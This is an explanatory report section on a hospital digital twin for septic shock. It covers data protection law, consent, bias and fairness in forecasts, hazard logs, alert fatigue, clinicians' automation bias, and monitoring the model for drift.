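The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Medical care is one exception, so a hospital does not normally need a patient's consent to run the twin as part of treatment. It must still collect data for a stated purpose, use no more than that purpose requires, and keep the data no longer than necessary.

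An arterial line sampled 125 times a second produces 10.8 million values a day, while one average per minute produces 1,440. The hospital has a reason to keep the full trace if its shape makes the twin's predictions more accurate, but will struggle to justify storing it if the twin uses only the averages.

Using a patient's data to improve the model for future patients is a different purpose from treating that patient. The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards, but a manufacturer's routine product development may not count as research. Replacing names with codes does not necessarily take the data outside the GDPR, because coded data are still personal data for anyone who can reasonably trace them back to the patient.

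Reusing patient data to train AI may become easier. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 the Council agreed a position that would allow AI developers to train on sensitive data under new safeguards. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until Parliament has a position.

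The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) adds another route for reuse, the European Health Data Space. Researchers and companies will be able to apply to a public body for health records and analyse them in a secure computer system. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms in medical devices, on anonymised or pseudonymised data, according to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, though countries can make exceptions for some public purposes. The law bans using the data to set insurance terms. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists application dates from March 2027 to March 2035, and most rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

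In the US, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use records for treatment and to improve its own care without asking the patient. Researchers generally need the patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or data without identifying details. A manufacturer that handles records for the hospital works under a contract that limits what it may do with them.

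*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a rule published in November requires hospitals to give patients their records within 15 days. Patients' right of access covers the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, so it probably includes the risks that the twin displayed.

### After discharge or death

When a patient leaves intensive care, several things remain, and the hospital needs a rule for each.

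| What remains | A workable rule |
|---|---|
| The log of inputs, software versions and displayed figures | Keep it for at least as long as the patient or family could sue |
| The estimates of this patient's blood volume and vessel tone | Stop updating them, and fit the twin afresh if the patient returns |
| The patient's readings in the data for improving the model | Keep them only if the law separately allows reuse, and without the name |
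| The ability to run new simulations of the patient | Allow it only for a stated purpose, such as investigating an incident |

Old estimates can harm patients as well as invade their privacy. If a twin began a patient's second admission with the blood volume it had inferred six months earlier, it could give bad advice until new readings corrected that estimate.

The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, although member states can pass their own rules. HIPAA protects health data for 50 years after death. Burr and colleagues imagine staff using a dead patient's twin to ask whether anything could have prevented the death, and note that existing ethical frameworks give little guidance on this. If a family asks whether noradrenaline would have saved their mother, the twin will produce a figure, but nobody can check it. A hospital that gave them the figure without saying so could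 cause needless guilt or an unfounded lawsuit.

Ownership is also unclear. Burr and colleagues describe proposals for data trusts, patient cooperatives and profit-sharing with patients, none of which has much legal precedent.

### Whether a doctor's signature is enough

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A digital twin that only advises seems to fall outside this restriction because a doctor decides, though a credit case makes that less certain.

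In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

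Hospitals could have the same gap, since a doctor cannot explain how the twin reached a risk estimate of 12%. But the ruling concerned credit scores, so applying it to a twin is an extrapolation. The banks in the case almost always followed the score, while a doctor has also examined the patient and seen other evidence.

By this reasoning, a signature does not protect the hospital if doctors approve whatever the twin recommends. High agreement proves little, since the twin and the doctor may both be right. A better test is to have doctors record their own choice before they see the twin's. Suppose they disagree with the twin in 50 of 200 decisions. If they then switch to the twin's choice in 48 of those 50, its recommendations in effect determine the disputed cases, whereas if they switch in only 15, their own judgement still counts.

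The distinction matters in intensive care because the exceptions are narrower for health data. A solely automated decision based on such data needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A sedated patient cannot consent, so without such a law a hospital could not leave the choice between fluid and noradrenaline to the twin. Where Article 22 applies, patients can also demand human intervention, contest the decision and ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

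British law now asks whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. HIPAA has no equivalent restriction.

### Telling patients, and letting them refuse

Consent to the use of data is separate from consent to treatment. The GDPR requires a hospital to tell patients how it uses their data, even when it does not need their consent to use it. The AI Act also requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but this duty applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and generally not to medical devices.

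Consent to treatment concerns the treatment's risks and the alternatives. English law requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, but it has no specific rule about software. US law varies by state. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment, though in an emergency they can do so as soon as reasonably possible.

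Hospitals do not ask permission for every risk score or laboratory analyser, and patients would learn little from a separate notice for each. This is a good argument for treating software that only speeds up a calculation the same way, but a weaker one when the software gives advice that changes the patient's treatment and that the doctor cannot check. A general notice would therefore be enough for the septic shock forecast, but a doctor who relies on the comparison of fluid with noradrenaline should mention it when explaining the treatment.

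A patient who can make decisions may refuse the fluid or the noradrenaline. Patients generally have no right to choose which tools a doctor consults, though under the GDPR they can object to some uses of their data, and a hospital may sometimes override the objection. The hospital could offer to turn off the comparison. Patients would lose little by refusing it now, because no trial has shown that it helps. If a trial showed that it saved lives, the doctor would have to explain the risk of refusing the comparison.

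Most patients whose septic shock is severe enough for the twin to be used are too ill for this conversation. Doctors can give an unconscious patient urgent treatment without consent. In England they must act in the patient's best interests and consult relatives where practicable, but relatives cannot normally consent for an adult unless the patient or a court has appointed them. Many US states let a relative decide.

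A validated forecast fits easily within emergency care, but an unvalidated comparison does not, because the hospital has no good reason to believe that using it benefits the patient. Staff can tell relatives about the twin at the first family meeting and tell the patient after recovery, when the patient can also object to reuse of the data. A trial of the twin would need approval under the separate rules for emergency research.

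### Being represented by a simulation

Koen Bruynseels and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology argued in 2018 that digital twins raise an ethical problem beyond data and consent, because they could change the meaning of health. Engineers judge an engine partly against its own past, and a medical twin could likewise define what is normal for one person. People without symptoms might then be assigned graded risks instead of simply being considered healthy. According to Burr and colleagues, Bruynseels's team also warned that being expected to fall ill "may make you sick, weak or short-lived".

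This argument is strongest for a twin that follows someone for decades. A patient in septic shock is plainly ill and needs the twin for only a few days. A forecast cannot discourage an unconscious patient, but it can discourage staff, and doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw treatment. The septic shock twin avoids much of that danger because it predicts blood pressure, not survival. The hospital should therefore be wary of any update that displays a predicted risk of death.

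In a 2021 article, the ethicist Matthias Braun asked how far a digital twin can represent a person and when such representation is justifiable. He worried that others may come to deal with the simulation instead of the person, and he thought it important that people have control over how they are simulated.

A model of blood flow represents a few quantities and cannot express what the patient values, so nobody should treat it as if it did. But staff can neglect a patient in favour of a simple model as easily as a detailed one. A doctor who focuses on the screen may never learn from the patient's daughter that her father's blood pressure is usually high, and that a target of 65 mmHg may be too low for him. The patient cannot correct the twin, so someone must be able to do so on his behalf, for example by having staff change the target.

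### What patients think

Surveys have mostly asked patients about simpler technology. *Patient trust and readiness for digital health-enabled precision care after heart transplantation* (Tessari, Esenia and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 93 heart transplant recipients at a hospital in Padua, Italy. Its 43 questions covered apps, wearable devices and remote monitoring, but not digital twins.

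Three-quarters of respondents agreed that technology could improve the monitoring of their health, and 74% thought that an app or device would be more useful and reliable if it included guidance from their own clinicians. But 53% preferred a doctor's advice to an app's, and 31% were uncomfortable with a device monitoring them in place of a doctor. Nearly half feared that someone would misuse their data or share it without consent (47%). Still, 77% supported using their data for clinical research, and 74% felt safer if they could withdraw consent at any time.

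Half of the 16 participants who used technology for an hour a day or less were uncomfortable with monitoring by a device, compared with 4 of the 30 who used it for six hours or more. These groups are small, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The participants were also outpatients who depended on the clinic and may trust their doctors more than most people do.

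A larger survey found more unease. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed about 11,000 American adults, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Opinion may have changed since then, as AI chatbots were only starting to spread.

The Padua results support having a doctor the patient knows explain the twin's advice, and letting patients control how their data is reused. The option to withdraw consent at any time is far more practical for an outpatient with a phone than for a sedated patient whose twin updates 96 times a day.

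### How a twin can serve some patients worse

Bias can enter the data before anyone builds a model. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can distort the reading. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within minutes of them. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

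A digital twin for septic shock that monitored patients for fluid in the lungs would probably use a pulse oximeter. It would then miss falling oxygen levels more often in Black patients and could keep recommending fluid after more fluid had become dangerous. More training data would not remove this error if it all came from the same kind of sensor.

The choice of what to predict can also cause bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex needs. It predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Selecting patients by illness would have raised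 the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a check against costs. If the septic shock twin learned from nurses' responses instead of the pressure itself, patients whom nurses reached late would appear to be at lower risk.

Finally, the twin can help only those who have access to it. A twin that the manufacturer tested only on patients with an arterial line excludes units that seldom use one. Burr and colleagues report that rural hospitals often lack the infrastructure, that poorer families may be unable to pay, and that some communities may stay away because of past mistreatment. When these patients are missing from the records, the next version is less reliable for them.

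### Checking the forecasts by group

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for a smaller group. In a hypothetical check, developers take one forecast of about 30% from each of 1,200 patients.

| | Patients | Expected pressure drops | Actual drops | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ethnic group | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| Smaller ethnic group | 200 | 60 | 84 | 42% |
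| Everyone | 1,200 | 360 | 384 | 32% |

The total looks fine, but the twin underestimates the risk for the smaller group. With 200 patients, the true rate for that group plausibly lies between 35% and 49%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 patients and 8 drops, the range would be about 20% to 60%, too wide for the check to detect the problem. A hospital with few patients from a group therefore needs to pool results with other hospitals.

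Privacy law makes it harder to check whether a digital twin's errors differ between ethnic groups. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as sensitive data, and many European hospitals do not record it, so they may be unable to find such differences.

Adding ethnicity to the model might correct its figures but conceal the cause of the errors, such as a faulty sensor or late treatment. It can also harm patients. In 2021 US kidney specialists dropped a race term from the standard equation for kidney function, partly because it made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier and could delay their care.

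### Why fairness measures conflict

People can reasonably want a 30% forecast to mean the same thing for everyone, and want the twin to miss the same share of pressure drops in each group. These aims usually conflict when drops are more common in one group than in the other, unless the forecasts are perfect.

Suppose the twin gives each patient a risk of either 10% or 50%, both figures are exactly right in both groups, and the twin raises an alert at 50%.

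| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 50% forecast | 250 | 500 |
| Patients with a pressure drop | 200 | 300 |
| Drops that the twin caught | 125 (63%) | 250 (83%) |
| False alerts among patients without a drop | 125 of 800 (16%) | 250 of 700 (36%) |

The forecasts are equally accurate in meaning, but the twin misses more of the drops in group A and raises more false alerts in group B. The reason is a relation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017:

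false alert rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

The false alert rate equals p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s, where p is the share of patients who have a drop, v is the share of alerts that are right, and s is the share of drops that the twin catches. Half of all alerts are right in both groups, so (1 − v) / v equals 1. The false alert rate is then 0.25 × 0.63, or about 0.16, in group A and 0.43 × 0.83, or about 0.36, in group B. If p differs between the groups and v is the same, s and the false alert rate cannot both be equal across the groups.

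For a bedside forecast, calibration should come first, because a nurse has to read 30% the same way for every patient. The hospital should still look at the missed drops. It could lower the alert threshold for everybody, which would catch more drops in group A but cause more false alerts in both groups. It should also ask why group B has more drops, since these patients may be reaching intensive care later.

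### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) addresses patient care decision support tools in § 92.210. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these tools include paper flowcharts as well as software, so the rule would cover a clinical digital twin.

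Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This duty covers the twin because it uses age. Hospitals that search only for such inputs might miss racial bias in oximeter readings, which do not measure race, but the rule's general ban on discriminating through decision tools still applies.

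In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the provisions of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). The section on decision tools remains in force.

Enforcement against racial discrimination has probably weakened even so. In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately, without notice or public comment. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged decisions based on race.

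The Section 1557 rule borrows much of its ban on race discrimination from those regulations, so it is unclear what HHS would do about a twin that unintentionally harmed one racial group. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. A hospital that found a 12-point error like the one above could find it hard to justify continuing to use the forecast.

### Harms on record and harms in prospect

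Researchers have measured the errors of oximeters and the cost algorithm in real patients, but they have no comparable evidence of harm from digital twins, partly because hospitals use so few.

| Harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A sensor misleads staff more often in one group | Documented for pulse oximeters |
| Software gives one group less help than its illness warrants | Documented for the cost algorithm |
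| Staff put patient data into outside software without approval | Documented for an AI reference tool |
| Insurers or employers penalise people for predicted illness | Documented occasionally for genetic tests, predicted for twins |
| A model that keeps learning makes its own bias worse | Predicted for twins |
| Being graded by risk makes healthy people anxious or stigmatised | Predicted for twins |

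The third row refers to Monument Health, a healthcare organisation in South Dakota and Wyoming. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that Monument Health blocked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, after finding that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records. The article reports no injury to those patients. A hospital's own twin could make staff less tempted to use outside tools, or could give them a new reason to do so if they wanted a chatbot to explain its output.

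Maung and colleagues give the example of an insurer that learns of someone's predicted risk of chronic disease and refuses cover. The nearest precedent is genetic testing. Burr and colleagues report that genetic discrimination was rare but persistent after the US banned it in health insurance and employment. An insurer would have almost no use for a one-hour blood pressure forecast but far more for a lifelong heart twin, so a hospital that extended its twin beyond intensive care would need to reconsider who can see its predictions.

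## Keeping the twin safe once clinicians rely on it

Once staff use a twin every day, ordinary faults such as a badly placed sensor can change a patient's treatment. A hospital can plan for these faults with a *hazard log*, a list of the ways a system could hurt someone. Each entry lists the hazard, its cause, the harm it could cause, the control that makes the harm less likely, and the risk that remains.

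### The NHS standards and three entries in a log

In England, the clinical risk management standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital makes its own assessment, since software that is safe in one unit may be dangerous in another with different pumps and fewer nurses. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the hazard log should track each hazard from detection through to monitoring, with dated updates. A manufacturer that already follows ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, must still meet DCB0129.

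The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS bodies must "have regard to" them. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to bind NHS bodies more tightly and to cover IT suppliers too. NHS England is reviewing the standards, partly because focus groups in 2025 found gaps in their coverage of AI and of monitoring after a system goes live. A hospital can use the method for its twin now, but will have to work out much of the monitoring for itself.

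In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) based their safety assessment of the AI Clinician, a program that recommends sepsis treatment, on four clinical hazards. The entries below are invented examples for the septic shock twin.

| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure reads too high | Sensor sits 10 cm too low | Staff miss low pressure, and organs lose blood supply | Nurse checks the height every shift and after moving the patient; software compares the reading with an arm cuff and flags a gap of 10 mmHg | Medium: the error is about 7 mmHg, too small to trigger the flag |
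| Doctor accepts wrong advice to give fluid | The twin compares the treatments on blood pressure and ignores the lungs | Fluid leaks into the lungs, and the patient needs a ventilator | Doctor examines the lungs first; hospital hides the comparison until there is trial evidence | Medium: a tired doctor may skip the examination |
| Screen shows an old forecast | Data from the drug pumps stop arriving | Staff rely on a low risk that no longer applies | Screen shows the time of the last update and goes blank after 20 minutes | Low: the bedside alarm still works |

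The sensor error is the most deceptive of these. An arterial line measures pressure through a tube of fluid, so the sensor has to be level with the heart. If it sits 10 cm too low, the extra fluid adds about 7 mmHg, and a true pressure of 60 appears as 67. The monitor's alarm, set at 65, does not sound. The twin fits its estimates to the false reading, for example by assuming more blood in circulation than the patient has. If it then forecasts 67 for the next hour and the monitor shows 67, any accuracy check that relies on this monitor will count the forecast as a success. Vallée describes this kind of failure, in which a twin stays internally coherent while diverging from the patient.

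Correcting the sensor creates another danger, because the reading falls from 67 to 60 within seconds although the patient's condition has not changed. With the weights in the earlier updating example, the twin's estimate would move only to about 62.5 at first, and the updating rule would adjust the twin as if the patient's blood vessels had relaxed or the patient had lost blood. Staff therefore need a way to mark the correction so that the twin discards the false readings and refits.

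### How many alerts staff can use

With Hospital A's accuracy from the earlier alert calculation, a forecast every 15 minutes produces about 21 alerts per patient per day, 13 of them false. A full ten-bed unit would get an alert about every seven minutes.

A nurse who looks after two such patients for 12 hours would also get about 21 alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of NHS hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses described their own behaviour at one point in time, so the study cannot show that the alerts caused it. However, 30 of 48 studies of alerts in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* also found mainly negative effects, and staff in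 some hospitals switched the alarms off.

Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, tested Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of the same event as the twin, in intensive care. They recorded the arterial pressure of 40 patients in Lausanne while a kidney machine removed fluid from their blood, and calculated the index afterwards, so staff never saw it. The index had an AUROC of 0.89, but it was above its alarm threshold 33% of the time, while pressure was below 65 mmHg only 11% of the time. The average warning came 103 seconds before the event. Of the 147 alarms with no other alarm in the hour before, 33 were followed by an event. The index also tracked the patient's current pressure almost perfectly, so it would have given staff little information beyond what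 the monitor already showed.

One remedy is to silence the software for a time after each alert. P-WIN, which predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in children's intensive care, used a 12-hour pause. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run on 1,005 patients in Philadelphia. The software produced one alert per patient about every five days and caught 73% of emergencies at least an hour ahead, while staff meetings held to identify high-risk patients caught 23%. But only 4% of the alerts were right. A 12-hour pause would not suit the septic shock twin, because a patient's blood pressure could drop several times before the next alert.

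A hospital can also set the threshold by how many alerts staff will tolerate. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes setting it this way, with the clinical team agreeing on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. Suppose the unit accepts two alerts per patient per day, a tenth of the number above. If a tenth of the 96 daily forecasts precede a drop, and four forecasts precede each drop, the patient has about 2.4 drops a day. Two alerts could cover most of them only if the twin alerted once per drop and was almost always right. The staff therefore have to accept either more alerts or more missed drops, and should make that choice themselves.

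### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Staff learn to ignore a twin that gives too many false alerts, and after a run of good advice they can stop checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

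Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

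Intensive-care doctors did better in a simulation closer to the twin's use. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For six patients with sepsis, each doctor chose a dose of fluid and noradrenaline, then saw a recommendation that the doctor believed came from AI. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 unsafe ones still got through, although some of those doctors asked for a senior opinion. The unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure, so subtle errors on a busy night shift would probably get through more often.

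The most relevant experiment used complex cases and advice from a real model. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations looked better than the treating doctors' choices, but not in complex cases. The researchers then gave six of these complex cases to 228 US critical care doctors and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment.

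| What the doctors saw | Share of decisions that were optimal | Share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Two or three options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. The quality of the single recommendation does not explain its advantage. When it was poor, many doctors chose a treatment close to it but better, and a few wrote that the disagreement had made them reconsider. The drawback was that doctors chose exactly the recommended treatment more often, whether the advice was good or poor.

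This raises a concern about the septic shock twin, because its display of 40% and 10% resembles a list of options. The FDA prefers lists because it worries that clinicians will follow a single instruction, but in this experiment the list helped less. However, the doctors were reading written cases, spending a median of under two minutes on each, rather than treating patients whose blood pressure was falling.

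A hospital cannot judge these risks from the override rate alone. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, but staff may have been right to dismiss many of those alerts. A low rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. Each month, senior doctors could review a sample of decisions, including some where the doctor agreed with the twin, without being told how the patient fared.

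### Whether explanations and displayed uncertainty help

Designers often respond to automation bias by adding an explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

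The simulation by Festor and colleagues suggests why. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked more at the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe, but no more at the explanations beside it. They also did not turn back to the monitor or the patient's chart to see what was wrong.

There is less evidence on displaying uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues found two studies, and in one of them, showing the AI's level of certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the AI conveyed high certainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors who saw the uncertainty in an AI's reading of spine scans trusted it more and worked about seven seconds faster per scan. More trust and speed help only if the output is right, and the result does not show whether the doctors caught more mistakes.

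The twin's display should give staff information they can check, such as "Last laboratory result three hours old" or "2,500 ml of fluid counted today". A nurse can compare either of these with the chart, but a ranking of which inputs mattered most gives the nurse nothing to verify.

It is also unclear whether doctors should see the advice before or after making their own assessment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that they assess the patient first, which would also help a doctor's legal defence. But one study in Jackson and colleagues' review found better performance when the advice came first. The unit could try both orders in simulation before writing either into a protocol.

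### Working without the twin

The twin will sometimes be unavailable because of a network failure, an update or a fault. The screen should then remove the forecast and state the reason, because a frozen risk figure of 10% is more dangerous than no figure. The monitor's alarms must not pass through the twin's software, so that they keep working during an outage. Staff will go back to checking patients at fixed intervals, so managers cannot cut the number of nurses because of the forecast unless they can call in more during an outage.

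When the software restarts, it has missed some fluid and some dose changes given while it was down. A nurse should confirm the totals, and the forecasts should stay hidden until the twin has accurately predicted, say, two hours of readings.

Clinicians' skills can also fade when they rely on a tool. A 2025 study at four Polish endoscopy centres followed the introduction of AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors who had become used to the AI found precancerous growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, compared with 28% before it was introduced. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. A doctor who seldom has to judge whether a patient needs fluid could similarly lose that ability, and a trainee who uses the twin from the start may never gain it.

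An intensive-care unit could run some shifts each month without the twin and, on the others, have trainees write their own plans before seeing its advice. Simulations with deliberately wrong advice, also suggested in the SEP-1 review, would let staff practise disagreeing with the twin without risk to patients.

### How an accurate twin drifts

Drift, the loss of accuracy over time, can begin even if the software stays the same. The patients may change, for instance if the hospital starts accepting transfers who have already been ill for days. Practice may also change. If a unit adopts the 2026 guidelines' blood pressure target of 60 to 65 mmHg for older patients, nurses will deliberately leave some pressures below 65, and a twin trained on the old practice will forecast too few drops. A new model of drug pump may report doses a minute later than the old one.

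The updating rule can also cause drift within one patient's stay. Suppose the model leaves out fluid that leaks from the blood vessels at 50 ml an hour, which comes to 3.6 litres over three days. If the readings do not fully correct the error, the twin could overestimate the blood volume and compensate by estimating slacker vessels. Its pressure forecasts might stay accurate while its comparison of giving fluid with giving noradrenaline went badly wrong, and testing the forecasts would not reveal the error.

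In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems, including a sepsis tool, in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. None was a digital twin, and nobody changed the models during that time.

| Sepsis tool | Before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

In the first six months, the tool still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its risk estimates had already become too extreme, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Taken alone, a calibration slope of 0.69 means that events forecast at 90% happen 82% of the time, and those forecast at 10% happen 18% of the time.

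Missing inputs and late data were associated with the sepsis tool's loss of calibration, while changes in patients' demographics had almost no association with it. This is useful for monitoring because a hospital can count missing readings immediately, whereas sepsis diagnoses took three days to two weeks to reach the records. The study cannot prove that the missing data caused the drift. Staff also saw the alerts and could act on them, so some of the fall in the calibration slope may reflect high-risk patients whom early treatment saved.

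Few manufacturers seem prepared for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes reserving extra monitoring for AI devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause meaningful harm. The twin's treatment comparison would qualify for extra monitoring under that test too.

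### Monitoring forecasts that staff act on

Because staff prevent some of the drops that the twin predicts, simply comparing its forecasts with outcomes can make an accurate twin look inaccurate. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) showed that a hospital can monitor the twin using only patients who got no extra treatment, if it compares patients with the same forecast and one of two conditions holds. Either staff chose whom to treat using only information that the analysis includes, or the bias in their choice stays the same over time.

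Suppose that in spring a twin forecasts a risk of a drop of about 30% for 400 patients across a group of hospitals. Staff treat the 200 who look worst, and 50 of the other 200 (25%) have a drop. In autumn, the forecast and the number treated are the same, but 70 of the 200 untreated patients (35%) have a drop. Neither figure is the true risk for all 400 patients, because staff treated the sicker ones. But if staff chose whom to treat in the same way both times, the risk under usual care has risen by ten percentage points while the twin's forecast has stayed the same. If nurses had become better at spotting the sicker patients in the meantime, the untreated group would be healthier, which could hide the drift.

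Staff can follow such results with a running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart:

new total = max(0, old total + y − p − 0.05)

Here y is 1 if a drop followed and 0 if not, p is the forecast, and the 0.05 stops small chance differences from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With forecasts near 30% and a limit of 10, it would raise a false alarm about once in 6,000 independent forecasts and would detect a rise in the true rate to 40% after about 170. A unit with 20 septic shock patients a month, and one independent forecast from each, would need more than eight months to detect that rise, so hospitals have to pool their results and watch for missing data in the meantime.

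Feng and colleagues' monitoring chart adjusts its limits as the mix of patients changes. On records of surgical patients, it raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicts nausea after an operation. A version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

Nurses adjust noradrenaline all day, so it is hard to tell whether a dose change was usual care or a response to the septic shock twin's warning. A *hold-out set* avoids this problem. It is a randomly chosen group of patients whose forecasts the software hides, but who still get the ordinary alarms and every treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes updating a model only on such patients, and gives a method for choosing a group large enough to update the model well but no larger than necessary.

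*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that hold-out sets are generally necessary for monitoring and updating these models. Holding patients out is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the twin helps, since they lose nothing of proven value. If a trial showed that the forecast saves lives, held-out patients would give up a real benefit so that later patients could have an accurate model. An ethics committee might then accept holding out 5% of patients but not 50%. In a unit with 240 such patients a year, 5% is 12 people, so data would again have to be pooled.

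### When to recalibrate and when to switch off

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance and make sure they can restore the previous version. The figures below are for the septic shock forecast and are invented.

| What monitoring finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Over 5% of pump or laboratory readings late or missing | Hide the affected forecasts and repair the data feed |
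| Observed drops in the hold-out group 25% above the forecast total, ranking unchanged | Find the cause, then recalibrate and run the new version silently |
| AUROC down by 0.05, or large errors in one group of patients | Suspend the forecast, for that group or for everybody, and revise the model |
| A serious injury in which the twin may have played a part, or forecasts nobody can explain | Switch off at once and preserve the logs |

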